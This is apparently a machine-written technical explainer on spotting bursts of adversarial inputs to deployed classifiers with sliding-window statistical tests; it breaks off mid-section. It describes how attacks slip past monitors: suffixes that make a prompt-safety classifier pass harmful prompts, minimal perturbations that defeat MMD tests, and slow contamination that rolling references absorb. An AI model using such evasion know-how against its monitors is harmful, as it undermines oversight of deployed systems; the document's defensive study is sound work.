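# Detecting bursts of adversarial inputs with sliding-window statistical tests

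## What a windowed p-value test is and what a drop means

A sliding-window test is a way to detect, while a machine-learning system is running, that the inputs reaching it have changed. The systems discussed here are classifiers, programs that sort each input into one of a fixed set of categories, such as spam or not spam for an email, or malware or harmless for an Android app. Engineers train a classifier on examples and then deploy it, after which it receives a stream of inputs from people they don't know. Most of these are valid inputs from legitimate users, but some may be adversarial inputs, which an attacker has altered so that the classifier gets them wrong. *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual method. The attacker takes an input that the classifier handles correctly, such as the feature list of a malicious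 app, and looks for the smallest change that changes the classifier's label while leaving the app able to do its damage.

An attacker who finds an alteration that works has reason to reuse it, and one who is still looking may send hundreds of near misses. Either way, the adversarial inputs often arrive in a burst, close together in the stream. These bursts are what a sliding-window test may be able to detect.

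Monitoring the classifier's error rate would be more direct, but it requires the true labels. *The Blind Spot Paradox* (2026) notes that error-rate monitors assume each true label arrives before the next prediction. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) points out that labels typically do not arrive in real time for classifiers that screen prompts to language models, and a periodic offline check may find a problem only after days or weeks. So the monitor has to use the inputs themselves, or what the classifier computes about them.

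### The monitoring loop

The procedure is a short loop:

1. Before monitoring starts, collect a reference set. This is a stored sample of valid inputs, or of some number computed from each of them, such as the classifier's score.
2. Let the stream run until the window is full. The window is the most recent w inputs.
3. Compare the window with the reference set and compute a p-value, which comes out small when the two differ by more than chance usually produces.
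4. If the p-value is below a threshold chosen in advance, say 0.01, raise an alarm.
5. When the next input arrives, drop the oldest one from the window, add the new one, and go back to step 3.

Leong's monitor for safety classifiers is a simple example. It stores the first w scores of the stream (w is 100 or 200) as the reference set, keeps a sliding window of the same length, and measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. It raises no alarms until it has seen 2w inputs, enough to fill both the reference set and the window. Leong sets a threshold on the gap and never computes a p-value, but with both sample sizes fixed, a larger gap always means a smaller p-value, so a threshold on the gap is equivalent to a threshold on the p-value.

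*Cluster-Specific Localized Drift Detection for Efficient Batch Model Adaptation* (2026) credits the two-window idea to Kifer and colleagues in 2004. Methods still differ in their choice of reference set. In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) used both common variants. Their reference slid along just behind the window on public benchmark streams and stayed fixed on a table of 137.5 million rows from the Turkish online retailer Trendyol. A sliding reference adapts to harmless change, but it also adapts to an attack. Once the burst has entered the reference, the two samples look alike again and the p-value recovers. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) describes the same problem for a reference that keeps absorbing every new input. A fixed reference avoids this, but ordinary traffic slowly moves away from it until the p-value is always low. For bursts, a fixed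 reference is the better starting point, provided somebody refreshes it from inputs they trust.

### Why test a group

Suppose a classifier gives one valid input in five a confidence below 70%. An adversarial input with 65% confidence is then unremarkable, and rejecting every input below 70% would also reject a fifth of valid inputs. But among fifty consecutive valid inputs, we expect only about ten below 70%. If thirty of the fifty fall below it, chance is no longer a serious explanation, even though none of the thirty was unusual by itself.

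Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2022), in *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, also found that image-classifier detectors that take little compute and score inputs one at a time can miss a change that is present in the group. Similarly, several weak results can add up to stronger evidence. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, give an example of five independent studies that each yield a p-value of 0.10. None of them passes the customary 0.05 threshold, but a standard formula for combining them gives a p-value of 0.01.

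The monitor can't detect a burst until it has received a batch of adversarial inputs, so the first ones always get through.

### Null hypothesis, p-value, power, false alarm

The null hypothesis is the assumption that the window and the reference set come from the same distribution. A two-sample test reduces the difference between the two sets to a single number. The p-value is the probability of getting a number at least that large if the null hypothesis is true.

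One common way to compute the p-value is to pool the window and the reference set, randomly split the pooled inputs into two groups of the original sizes, measure the difference again, and repeat this many times. If 12 of 999 random splits give a difference at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (12 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.013, where the added ones count the real split. The method is sound because every split is equally likely under the null hypothesis. Pullu and colleagues used 1,000 splits for one of their tests and 200 for a faster one.

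A false alarm is an alarm when there is no attack. If the null hypothesis holds and the threshold is 0.01, the false alarm rate per window is 1%. The chance of at least one false alarm over a whole stream is higher, because the monitor tests many windows. Power is the probability that the test raises an alarm when there is an attack. It depends on the test, on how unusual the adversarial inputs are, and on the contamination fraction, which is the share of the window they make up.

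### Two designs under one name

The tests described so far compute one p-value for each window. Other monitors compute a p-value for each input and then check whether the window contains too many small ones. Both kinds use a sliding window and apply a threshold to a quantity derived from p-values, so it is easy to mistake a result about one for a result about the other.

The per-input number is a conformal p-value. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, set out the standard construction. A scoring function gives every input a strangeness score, for instance its distance from the centre of the training data. The p-value of a new input is

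p = (number of reference scores at least as large as the new score + 1) / (number of reference scores + 1).

With 99 reference inputs, of which three are at least as strange as the new one, p is 4/100 = 0.04. Burger (2025), in *Distribution-Free Process Monitoring with Conformal Prediction*, proposes plotting these values for a factory process on a chart with one horizontal line and treating any point below the line as a signal. This chart has no window, and with the line at 0.05, one valid input in twenty produces a signal. Counting low p-values over a window fixes this. Among fifty valid inputs, two or three conformal p-values below 0.05 are normal, and ten or more would occur in fewer than one window in five thousand if the p-values were independent.

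*Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2020) presents this kind of monitor for a simulated self-driving car. In one version, each camera frame gets a conformal p-value, and the monitor combines the last 5, 10 or 20 p-values into a score that grows only when many of them are small.

The two designs can disagree about the same window. If fifty inputs all sit at exactly the median distance from the centre of the training data, each gets a conformal p-value of about 0.5. The second design then has no small p-values to count and raises no alarm. A two-sample test on the same distances gives a tiny p-value, because the fifty distances are identical while those in the reference set are widely spread. This matters because an attacker's inputs may well be similar to each other without being individually unusual.

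### Without an attack the p-value does not stay high

A p-value can be low even when nothing is wrong. When Grosse and colleagues ran the test on harmless data with a threshold of 0.05, it accepted the null hypothesis around 95% of the time whatever the sample size, so about one harmless sample in twenty had a p-value below 0.05. This contradicts their statement that the p-value for legitimate data "should always be very high".

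When there is no effect, p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so one in ten is below 0.1 and one in twenty is below 0.05 (Horgan, 2021, *p value variability and subgroup testing*). If the window comes from the same distribution as the reference set, the real difference is equivalent to one more shuffled difference, so it is equally likely to hold any rank among the other 999. *Manipulating the Alpha Level Cannot Cure Significance Testing* describes the p-value under a true null hypothesis as "designed to look like pure noise".

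A healthy monitor that tests separate blocks of inputs might log p-values of 0.71, 0.08, 0.94, 0.33, 0.52 and 0.03. If the window moves one input at a time, neighbouring windows share nearly all their inputs, so the p-value drifts instead of jumping. It still covers the whole range over time, and a slow slide from 0.9 to 0.1 can look like a trend.

In practice, p-values on normal traffic are only roughly evenly spread. Conformal p-values come in fixed steps (with 99 reference inputs, the smallest possible value is 0.01), and because every window is compared with the same reference set, an unlucky set skews all the results together. Some tests also produce high p-values by design. A monitor that tests ten independent features, takes the smallest p-value and multiplies it by ten to correct for testing ten will report the maximum of 1 about a third of the time, so a fall from 1 to 0.3 in its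 log means very little.

### How much a drop is worth

If two independent windows contain no attack, the chance that the second p-value is smaller than the first equals the first p-value. Greenland and colleagues give the example of 0.03, where a repeat is at least as small only 3% of the time. By the same rule, if the first p-value is 0.6, the second falls below half of that, 0.3, with probability 0.3. First p-values average ½, so across all such pairs the second is less than half the first with probability ½ × ½, or 25%, and less than a tenth of the first with probability ½ × 1/10, or 5%.

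In a quiet stream, the p-value falls by at least half at one step in four, and by at least a factor of ten at one step in twenty. About four in five of those halvings end at a value still above 0.05, too high to trigger an alarm at any sensible threshold.

P-values also vary during a real attack, so drops are no more trustworthy then. Horgan calculates that for a test with 50% power at a threshold of 0.05, about one result in four is below 0.01 and about one in four is above 0.2. Two windows inside the same burst can easily give 0.008 and then 0.3, so a rise in the p-value doesn't mean the attack has stopped.

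A rule that alarms on a tenfold drop has the same false alarm rate per window, 5%, as a fixed threshold of 0.05, but it is less useful. A quarter of its false alarms come from windows whose p-value is above 0.05, and a steady attack that has already lowered the p-value to 0.001 must lower it to 0.0001 to trigger another alarm. A fixed threshold alarms on every window whose p-value is below it, regardless of earlier windows.

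### What an alarm leaves open

The chance of an attack depends on how common attacks are, which the p-value calculation does not include, so a p-value of 0.01 does not mean a 99% chance of an attack. This misreading is very common. In *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, including statisticians and teachers of statistics, and found people in every group who read p-values as probabilities of hypotheses. Wasserstein and Lazar explicitly reject this reading in *The ASA Statement on p-Values*, the American Statistical Association's 2016 guidance. Suppose a monitor tests 10,000 separate windows, ten of them under attack, with a threshold of 0.01 and 90% power. On average, it raises alarms on nine attacked windows and about 100 quiet ones, so only about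 one alarm in twelve comes from an attack.

A real difference need not come from an attack, either. Greenland and colleagues stress that a small p-value counts against the whole set of assumptions behind the test, without showing which of them failed. In Cai and Koutsoukos's simulation, the p-values fell when the car drove towards a speed-limit sign that the monitor's model reproduced badly, and rose again once the car had passed it. One of the tests that Pullu and colleagues ran raised an alarm on every window, changed or not, because the table contained identifier columns and the reference and current samples were drawn from it in different ways. Consecutive inputs that resemble one another, like video frames, can also produce low p-values when nothing has changed, because the calculation treats them as independent draws.

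When a two-sample test raises an alarm, the defender learns that somebody is probably interfering, but not which inputs in the batch they altered. Grosse and colleagues call this the main limitation of the approach. Conformal p-values at least let the defender rank the inputs by strangeness, but valid inputs get small p-values too.

Finally, the p-value can drop while the classifier is getting everything right. In Leong's tests, most of the changed traffic was harmful prompts, compared against a harmless reference set. Leong states that the experiment measures detection of a change in scores, not of lost accuracy. A classifier that correctly flagged a sudden wave of harmful prompts would set off the same alarm. A real attack can also set off the alarm and still fail. Cai and Koutsoukos ran 105 simulated drives past lines painted on the road to hijack the steering. Their monitor flagged all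 105, but the car crashed in only 69.

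## Choosing what to measure and which test to run

When building a sliding-window monitor, choosing what to measure about each input matters more than choosing the test, because no test can detect an attack that leaves the measured signal unchanged. For a classifier, four obvious signals are the raw input, the embedding, the softmax outputs (the probabilities it assigns to the categories, which add up to one) and a single score, such as the probability that a prompt is harmful.

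*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared combinations of signal and test, and much later work builds on it. The researchers altered test images from two standard datasets, one of handwritten digits and one of small colour photographs, by adding noise, rotating them, removing some images from one class or turning them into adversarial inputs. They then counted how often each combination detected the change at a threshold of 0.05. Their percentages average over all these changes, not just attacks.

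### What each signal can show

Raw inputs contain all the information in the other three signals, since the classifier derives those signals from them. But an attack on an image usually makes small changes to many pixels, which are hard to detect among the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image. With 50 images, tests on raw pixels detected 26% of the changes that Rabanser and colleagues made, while the same tests on softmax outputs detected 47%. Raw inputs make more sense for data with a few dozen meaningful columns, such as the fields of a payment.

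An embedding has hundreds or thousands of values that reflect the distinctions the model has learned to make, and it can change even when the final output does not. Leong tested the embeddings of four classifiers that screen prompts, and the test raised an alarm on the first full window of changed traffic in all 120 streams. Harmful prompts are easy to tell from a harmless reference set, so this result is weak evidence about subtler attacks. Embeddings also change for harmless reasons, such as when users start writing about a new subject.

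Softmax outputs did best overall in the comparison by Rabanser and colleagues, and they need no extra computation because every classifier already produces them. In the same comparison, keeping only the predicted label instead of the whole softmax vector lowered the detection rate with 50 images from 47% to 12%. A monitor on softmax outputs will also react if users simply send more pictures of dogs than before, because the average probability of "dog" goes up.

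Monitoring a single score takes the least computation and needs only one test, but it can miss the attacks that work. Leong took 22 harmful prompts to which an automated attack had added a string of characters, so that a classifier built on the language model DeBERTa scored them as safe. When Leong put these prompts into a stream and monitored that classifier's scores, the monitor missed the attack in 38 of 40 runs, because the attack had lowered the scores to about 0.01, similar to those of harmless prompts. Llama Guard, a classifier that the attack had not targeted, gave the same prompts an average score of 0.78, compared with 0.05 for harmless ones, and a monitor on its scores raised an alarm in 14 of the 40 runs. These counts are rough because every run reused the same 22 prompts, but the better result with Llama Guard makes sense.

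This suggests a fifth signal, the difference between the scores of two classifiers. Leong flagged an input whenever the scores from DeBERTa and Llama Guard differed by more than they do on 95% of clean inputs. This rule flagged 37 of 49 attacked prompts that DeBERTa had passed as safe, but only 6 of 49 when the added string was random characters of the same length. The rule is less effective if the attacker has a copy of both classifiers. In a separate experiment with two versions of the same model, an attack on both at once got 6 of 13 prompts past the pair.

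Many different inputs produce the same embedding, softmax output or score. Rabanser and colleagues note that it is trivial to construct a case where the inputs change but these compressed signals do not. They expected such cases to be very rare when nobody is trying to cause them, and wrote that their approach was "not put forth as a defense against worst-case adversarial attacks". Against an attacker, it seems sensible to monitor the softmax outputs together with something the attacker is less likely to have optimised against, such as a second classifier's score.

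### The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test compares two sets of single numbers, for instance the confidence values in the window and those in the reference set:

1. For some value z, compute the share of the window that is at or below z, and the share of the reference set that is at or below z.
2. Repeat this for every value that occurs in either set, and keep the largest gap, D.
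3. Raise an alarm if D exceeds a critical value.

For a window of w inputs and a reference set of n, the critical value is approximately

c(α) · √((n + w) / (n·w)), where c(α) = √(−½ · ln(α/2)).

α is the p-value threshold, and c is 1.358 at α = 0.05 and 1.628 at α = 0.01. With a window of 100 and a reference set of 10,000, the critical value at α = 0.05 is about 0.136.

In the earlier example, one valid input in five has a confidence below 70%, but thirty of the fifty inputs in the window do. The gap at 70% is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, well above the critical value of 0.19 for a window of 50, so the test raises an alarm.

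The formula also explains why a thinly spread attack is hard to detect. If a tenth of the window is adversarial, those inputs can shift the window's cumulative distribution by at most 0.1, even if they look nothing like valid inputs. In a window of 100 this is less than the critical value of 0.136, so the test raises an alarm only if the valid inputs happen to deviate in the same direction. Rabanser and colleagues found that, with 100 images, tests on softmax outputs detected 64% of changes that affected every image and 25% of those that affected one image in ten. They suggest that looking for individual outliers may work better in the second case.

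One practical trap is tied values. Classifiers often give many inputs a score that rounds to exactly 0 or 1, and the code has to count all the tied values before it measures the gap. Leong's first version handled ties wrongly, and Leong reran all 800 test runs after fixing this and one other defect. (The results barely moved.)

Softmax outputs and embeddings have many dimensions, but the KS test handles only one. The usual solution is to test each of the d dimensions separately and raise an alarm only if the smallest p-value is below α/d (the Bonferroni correction). This correction makes each test less sensitive. For a window of 100 and a reference set of 10,000, the critical gap rises from 0.136 for one dimension to 0.174 for ten and 0.231 for a thousand (the number of classes in the image dataset ImageNet). Even so, Rabanser and colleagues found, to their surprise, that many separate KS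 tests did about as well as a single test on all the dimensions together.

Separate tests can miss changes in how features vary together, though. Suppose that two features of a valid input are always both high or both low, with equal probability, while in an adversarial input exactly one is high, and it is equally likely to be either. Each feature is still high half the time, so the gap measured by each KS test is near zero, even though no adversarial input has the same combination of values as a valid one.

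### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) avoids this problem by comparing whole vectors. It starts from a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. The usual choice is

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / σ),

which equals 1 when the two vectors are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. With window inputs x₁ … x_w and reference inputs y₁ … y_n, the estimate is

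MMD² = 1/(w(w−1)) · Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + 1/(n(n−1)) · Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − 2/(wn) · Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ),

where the first two sums leave out the pairs with i = j. In words, this is the average similarity within the window, plus the average similarity within the reference set, minus twice the average similarity between the two. If the averages are 0.55, 0.40 and 0.42, then MMD² is 0.55 + 0.40 − 0.84 = 0.11. If both sets come from the same distribution, all three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. A burst of inputs that closely resemble each other raises the first average, even if none of them is unusual by itself.

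The constant σ sets the scale on which the kernel measures distance. Every pair of points looks completely different if σ is much too small, and the same if it is much too large. Rabanser and colleagues set σ to the median distance between all the points in both sets. Leong computes it once, before monitoring starts, so that the inputs in the window don't affect it.

The monitor computes a p-value from K random shuffles, so the p-value cannot fall below 1/(K + 1). With 200 shuffles the minimum is about 0.005, and a threshold of 0.001 requires at least 999 shuffles. P-values at the minimum also can't be ranked against each other. When Leong used 1,000 shuffles to test whether detection delay depended on the classifier, on the kind of change and on the combination of the two, all three p-values were exactly 1/1001. In a rerun with 10,000 shuffles, all three were below 0.0002.

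Shuffling for every window is slow, so Leong ran just one set of shuffles, on reference embeddings, and fixed the threshold at the MMD² value that 5% of them exceeded. On 30 windows of ordinary traffic per classifier, the false alarm rate ranged from 0% to 10%, which is roughly compatible with the intended 5% given so few windows. Even without shuffling, each new window of 100 inputs requires a million kernel computations if the reference set has 10,000 inputs, which is why Rabanser and colleagues stopped at 1,000 images when they used MMD.

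Another option is to train a new classifier to tell the window from the reference set, then test whether it does better than chance on inputs it has not seen. This hardly works for short windows because they provide too little training data. In experiments, it detected 11% of the changes with 50 images and 67% with 10,000.

### Coverage-based detection

In 2022, Bar-Shalom and colleagues proposed replacing the reference set with ten thresholds and ten bounds. Their method uses one number per input, the classifier's confidence, which they define as one minus the entropy of the softmax outputs. (Entropy is low when nearly all the probability is on one category.) Coverage at a threshold is the share of inputs whose confidence is at or above it.

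Before monitoring starts:

1. Compute the confidence of every reference input and sort the results.
2. Choose ten target shares, evenly spaced from 10% up to but not including 100%.
3. For each target share, search for a confidence threshold θ and a bound b, close to the target, such that with 99% certainty at least a share b of all valid inputs have a confidence of θ or more.

Then, for each window:

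4. For each of the ten thresholds, compute the share c of the window at or above it.
5. Where c is at or below b, record the shortfall b − c. Otherwise record zero.
6. Average the ten shortfalls to get V, test whether V is greater than zero with a t-test, and raise an alarm if the p-value is below the chosen threshold.

The bounds come from the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible count of reference inputs above a threshold when the true share is b. Because the search in step 3 tries several thresholds, Bar-Shalom and colleagues divide the allowed 1% error by the number of tries (16 for 49,000 reference inputs). If the bound at some threshold is 0.50 and only 15 of the 50 inputs in the window reach that threshold, the share is 0.30 and the shortfall is 0.20.

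The p-value in step 6 is somewhat suspect. The bounds hold for the whole population of valid inputs, but a window of 50 is a small sample, and its share above the middle threshold typically varies by about 7 percentage points either way. About half of attack-free windows will therefore fall short of that bound, and most will have V above zero. The t-test also treats ten comparisons on the same 50 inputs as 500 independent observations, which lowers the p-value further. It is safer to compute V on many windows of valid inputs and set the alarm threshold from those values.

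The method also only reacts when confidence drops. Attacks that make the classifier more confident than usual cause no shortfall, as with the attacked prompts that DeBERTa scored at about 0.01. In an appendix to the version published in 2023, Bar-Shalom and colleagues add matching upper bounds, so V also grows when too many inputs are confident. They left these bounds out of the main method because they never saw over-confidence in their experiments. A monitor meant to detect attacks should include the upper bounds.

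The coverage method's main advertised advantage is speed, since its time per window does not depend on the size of the reference set. With a simulated reference set of a million points and a window of 10, the 2022 preprint reports 0.000466 seconds for the coverage method and 95.3 seconds for KS on softmax outputs. (The published version reports 0.000519 and 97.1.) But the KS test in these timings sorts the reference set again for every window. Leong's monitor sorts it once and keeps the result. The gap between the two distributions can only peak at one of the window's own values, so each value needs only one lookup. For 1,000 dimensions and a window of 100, this comes to 100,000 lookups of about 20 steps each, which takes a fraction of a second. The coverage method does have a real speed advantage over MMD, but a much smaller one over a well-written KS test.

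The detection results are more persuasive. Bar-Shalom and colleagues used 49,000 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images as the reference set and altered the other 1,000, repeating this with 15 random splits. They tested 18 kinds of alteration. Five were gradient-based attacks, and the rest were noise, rotation, zoom and two collections of unusual photographs. They measured AUROC, the probability that a method gives an altered window a higher detection score than an unaltered one, so guessing would score 50%. The averages for ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, were as follows.

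| Method | Window 10 | Window 50 | Window 100 | Window 200 | Window 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS on softmax outputs | 61% | 87% | 89% | 94% | 100% |
| KS on embeddings | 72% | 81% | 75% | 76% | 86% |
| MMD on softmax outputs | 54% | 73% | 73% | 79% | 85% |
| MMD on embeddings | 75% | 87% | 83% | 83% | 83% |
| Coverage | 78% | 95% | 93% | 97% | 100% |

At a window of 50, the coverage method is clearly ahead, with a similar lead on two other image classifiers. By 1,000 inputs it no longer beats KS on softmax outputs. MMD may perform better than its rows show, because Bar-Shalom and colleagues limited its reference set to 1,000 images to save running time. The averages cover all 18 alterations, and detection is worse than average on the subtle attacks among them.

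For most classifiers, KS on softmax outputs is a reasonable default because it is simple, fast if the reference is sorted in advance, and close to the best at longer windows. The coverage method is worth the extra work when the window has to be short.

### How large the reference set should be, and where it should come from

In the KS formula, enlarging the reference set matters much less once it is about ten times as large as the window. For a window of 100, the critical gap at the 0.05 significance level is 0.192 with 100 reference inputs, 0.149 with 500, 0.142 with 1,000, and 0.136 with either 10,000 or a million. Using only part of a large reference set makes detection worse, as Bar-Shalom and colleagues argue, but the loss is tiny if that part has more than a few thousand inputs.

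A small reference set can make a test miss changes. Leong gradually mixed rephrased harmful prompts into a stream until they made up 30% of it. The KS monitor detected the change in 4 of 10 streams with a reference set of 100 scores, and in all 10 with 500 scores. In an earlier version of the study, Leong reported that another test was better at detecting weak signals. That advantage disappeared once both tests had the same reference data, and Leong withdrew the claim.

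The reference set also has to resemble the real traffic. When Leong replaced uniform harmless prompts with a harmless mixture of ordinary questions, code, creative writing and long conversations, the KS monitor's false alarm rate per stream rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Creative writing was the main cause. Recalibrating the threshold on a sample of the mixed traffic brought the rate down to 2.6%.

The classifier's own training data is usually a bad reference, even though it is already on hand. Classifiers tend to be more confident on examples they were trained on, so new valid inputs look different from the start. The raw data can differ too. Rabanser and colleagues found that the official training and test sets of the handwritten-digit dataset do not come from the same distribution. Many of the most unusual test images were sixes, and the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right.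 A KS test on the sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, when the Bonferroni threshold for 784 pixels was about 6 × 10⁻⁵. A monitor that used the training set as its reference would eventually raise an alarm over this harmless difference and keep raising it.

### Frozen or rolling

The reference set can stay frozen or roll forward with the stream. A rolling reference adapts to harmless change, but it also quickly absorbs a burst, and it fails against a patient attacker. Suppose the attacker raises the contamination fraction by one percentage point every 1,000 inputs, and the reference is traffic from about 1,000 inputs earlier. The window is then about one point more contaminated than the reference, so the true gap between them stays at 0.01 or less, even when half of the traffic is adversarial. With a frozen reference, the gap grows as contamination rises.

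Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Detection Fail?*, measured both effects on recordings from industrial control systems, which contain sensor readings instead of classifier inputs. They tested five attack detectors on three datasets and scored each by the probability that it rates a moment under attack as more abnormal than a normal moment. On a water-treatment dataset that included a ten-hour attack, one detector scored 0.814 with a frozen reference and 0.771 with a rolling one, because the rolling reference absorbed part of the attack. Pausing the updates whenever alarms were unusually frequent brought the score back up to 0.802. On a water-distribution dataset, normal behaviour had moved so far from the frozen reference that the same detector scored 0.450, worse than guessing, and updating with the pause rule raised its score by 0.335.

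Neither policy is best in every case. Across all 15 combinations of detector and dataset, never updating averaged 0.751 and always updating, with pauses, averaged 0.759. Shi and colleagues averaged 0.809 by updating only where the typical hour of the recording looked far more abnormal than expected from the reference. Updating would have worsened the results for all eight combinations that this rule did not select. However, they applied the rule in hindsight to complete recordings, and a long enough attack can also trigger it. The rule also did poorly on a set of short chemical-process recordings, where updating improved only 5 of the 17 it selected.

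Leong recommends a rolling reference for long deployments with harmless drift, although the study does not compare rolling and fixed references under gradual drift. Another option is to use both, as in *Q-TRACE* (2026), a design for detecting attacks on quantum key distribution (a way of exchanging encryption keys using single particles of light). It compares recent data with a fixed reference and with the data just before it. An attack that builds up slowly can get past the rolling comparison, but the fixed one eventually catches it. The preceding data is also noisy, so comparing 16 blocks of data with the previous 48 increases the variance of the result by a third.

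For a deployed classifier, an alarm from the rolling comparison means that something changed suddenly, and an alarm from the fixed one alone means that something changed slowly. A slow change could be harmless drift or a patient attacker, so a person should look at the inputs before refreshing the reference. If a fifth of the new reference is adversarial, a window that is also a fifth adversarial will look normal.

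### Comparing recent queries with each other

The tests so far compare the window with older, valid inputs, but some attacks are easier to find by comparing recent queries with one another. An attacker who can only see the classifier's answers has to search for a working adversarial input by trial and error, which can take tens of thousands of nearly identical queries, as Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) note in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*. One earlier detector, Blacklight, cuts each query into segments, stores short fingerprints of some of them, and flags a new query that shares too many fingerprints with an old one. It keeps one database for all users, so spreading the queries over several accounts doesn't help the attacker. But legitimate queries can also be near-duplicates, such as consecutive frames from a security camera. Lee and colleagues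 therefore add a second check on each group of similar queries, which tests whether the classifier's output probabilities depend on one another over time. In an attack they should, because the attacker uses each answer to choose the next query. In their tests, this method detected every attack sequence with a false positive rate of at most 6%, against 42% for an earlier detector. Neither method helps against an attacker who prepares adversarial inputs on a copy of the model and sends each of them once, because these inputs leave no near-duplicates. To detect them, the defender still has to compare the window with a reference set.

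## Do adversarial inputs lower the p-value?

Adversarial and valid inputs must come from different distributions, because a classifier with 95% accuracy misclassifies about 5% of valid inputs but, by definition, every adversarial input. A monitor doesn't have the true labels, though, so it needs to find another difference in the raw inputs, embeddings or outputs that is large enough to detect in a window of perhaps fifty inputs. Researchers have disagreed since 2017 about whether such a difference exists.

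### The first count

Grosse and colleagues set out to count how many adversarial inputs an MMD test needs. They attacked classifiers for three kinds of data: handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset (28 by 28 pixels), 129,013 Android apps with 955 yes-or-no features each, and 3,966 blood samples with five measurements each, about a third of them from people with breast cancer. They used four attacks:

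- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every feature a little, in whichever direction increases the classifier's error.
- The Jacobian-based saliency map approach (JSMA) changes only the few features with the most influence on the answer.
- An attack on support vector machines, which separate categories with a flat boundary, pushes the input straight across that boundary.
- An attack on decision trees, which sort an input by asking a series of questions about its features, changes as few of the answers as it can.

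They compared each sample of adversarial inputs with an equal-sized sample of valid ones. They ran the test on the raw features, with a threshold of 0.05 and 10,000 resamples for each p-value. They repeated every comparison 200 times with fresh random samples and called a sample size sufficient only if the test rejected the null hypothesis every time. This standard is strict, since 200 rejections out of 200 imply a power of at least about 98%. The smallest sufficient sizes were as follows.

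| Attack | Digits | Android apps | Blood samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| JSMA | 100 | 50 | 10 |
| Support vector machine | 10 | 10 | not run |
| Decision tree | over 500, if any | 50 | 50 |

Most of the results in the table are encouraging. The one failure is the decision-tree attack on the digits, because it changed only one pixel in 784 on average. Over sets of 1,000 images, the MMD from the training digits was 0.100 for that attack and 0.105 for unaltered test digits. JSMA, which changed about 20 pixels, scored 0.14, and a strong FGSM attack scored 0.603. Harmless changes can also score highly. Mirroring the digits gave 0.306, more than a weaker FGSM attack at 0.281.

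The results in the Android column are less impressive than they look, because FGSM and the support-vector-machine attack produce fractional feature values, while a real app either has a feature or lacks it. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that such inputs are easy to spot without a statistical test. They also dropped the requirement that an altered app still work, to give the attacker as much freedom as possible.

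Testing each category separately reduced the number of inputs needed for detection in some cases. For FGSM on Android apps, for instance, it fell from 50 to 10. Adversarial inputs can be grouped by their true category or by the wrong label the classifier gave them. The study's text recommends grouping by the classifier's label, but in its table, the decision-tree attack on digits was detected with 50 inputs when they were grouped by true category, and was not detected with 500 when they were grouped by the classifier's label. If the table is right, this is a problem for live monitoring, where only the classifier's label is available.

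The biggest difference between this experiment and a real monitor is that every suspicious sample contained only adversarial inputs. In a live stream, a window of 50 is entirely adversarial only if the attacker sends 50 inputs in a row with no other user's inputs in between. The table therefore shows a best case for the defender.

### A stronger attack, and no detection

Carlini and Wagner (2017) overturned this result within the year in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. They repeated the MMD test, one of ten detection methods they studied, with their own attack, which searches for the smallest total change that makes the classifier choose a particular wrong label. FGSM takes a single step and changes every pixel, so it leaves a much bigger trace.

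They first confirmed that the test accepts random samples of valid images. Then they gave it 100 adversarial images, and the p-value stayed above 0.05. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32 by 32 colour photographs in ten categories, it stayed above 0.05 even with 10,000 images, the whole test set. The attacker in this experiment didn't know that a detector existed.

This is mostly because the changes are so small. On one CIFAR-10 classifier, the attack needed to move images by an average Euclidean distance of only 0.169. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the change is spread evenly over all 3,072 of them, that is about 0.003 per value, less than one of the 255 brightness steps. Two unrelated photographs are roughly a hundred times as far apart. MMD on raw pixels depends only on distances between whole images, so a change this small hardly affects any of the three averages in its formula.

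Carlini and Wagner also give a reason to distrust good results on handwritten digits. The border pixels of a valid MNIST digit are almost always exactly zero, while typical attacks make some of them slightly positive. One of the ten detectors relied on this difference, though its designers didn't intend this. It worked on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 they found no detectable difference.

They concluded that statistical tests would not detect adversarial inputs without significant modification. Grosse and colleagues accepted in a footnote that attacks of this kind evade their defence, but added that they take more computation. This gives a defender little reassurance, because the defender has to assume that the attacker has enough computing power.

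A p-value above 0.05 does not show that two distributions are the same, because the test could have been too weak to detect a difference.

### Comparing embeddings instead of pixels

In *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2021) repeated an earlier experiment on CIFAR-10 with six attacks. They confirmed that the test failed to detect the attacks and traced the problem to the kernel, its settings and the data.

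A Gaussian kernel on raw pixels gives a change to an unimportant patch of sky the same weight as a change that makes the classifier label a cat as a dog. Earlier researchers also had not tuned the kernel's scale, although the test's power depends heavily on it. The third problem is that adversarial inputs may depend on one another, for instance when an attacker makes four versions of one photograph. This dependence makes the test reject the null hypothesis too often, as it does with video frames.

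Dependence among adversarial inputs is the least worrying of these problems for a monitor, because an extra alarm during an attack does no harm. Dependence among valid inputs does matter. Gao and colleagues replaced the shuffling with a resampling method made for dependent data.

Their main change was to the kernel:

k(x, y) = [(1 − ε) · s(x, y) + ε] · q(x, y).

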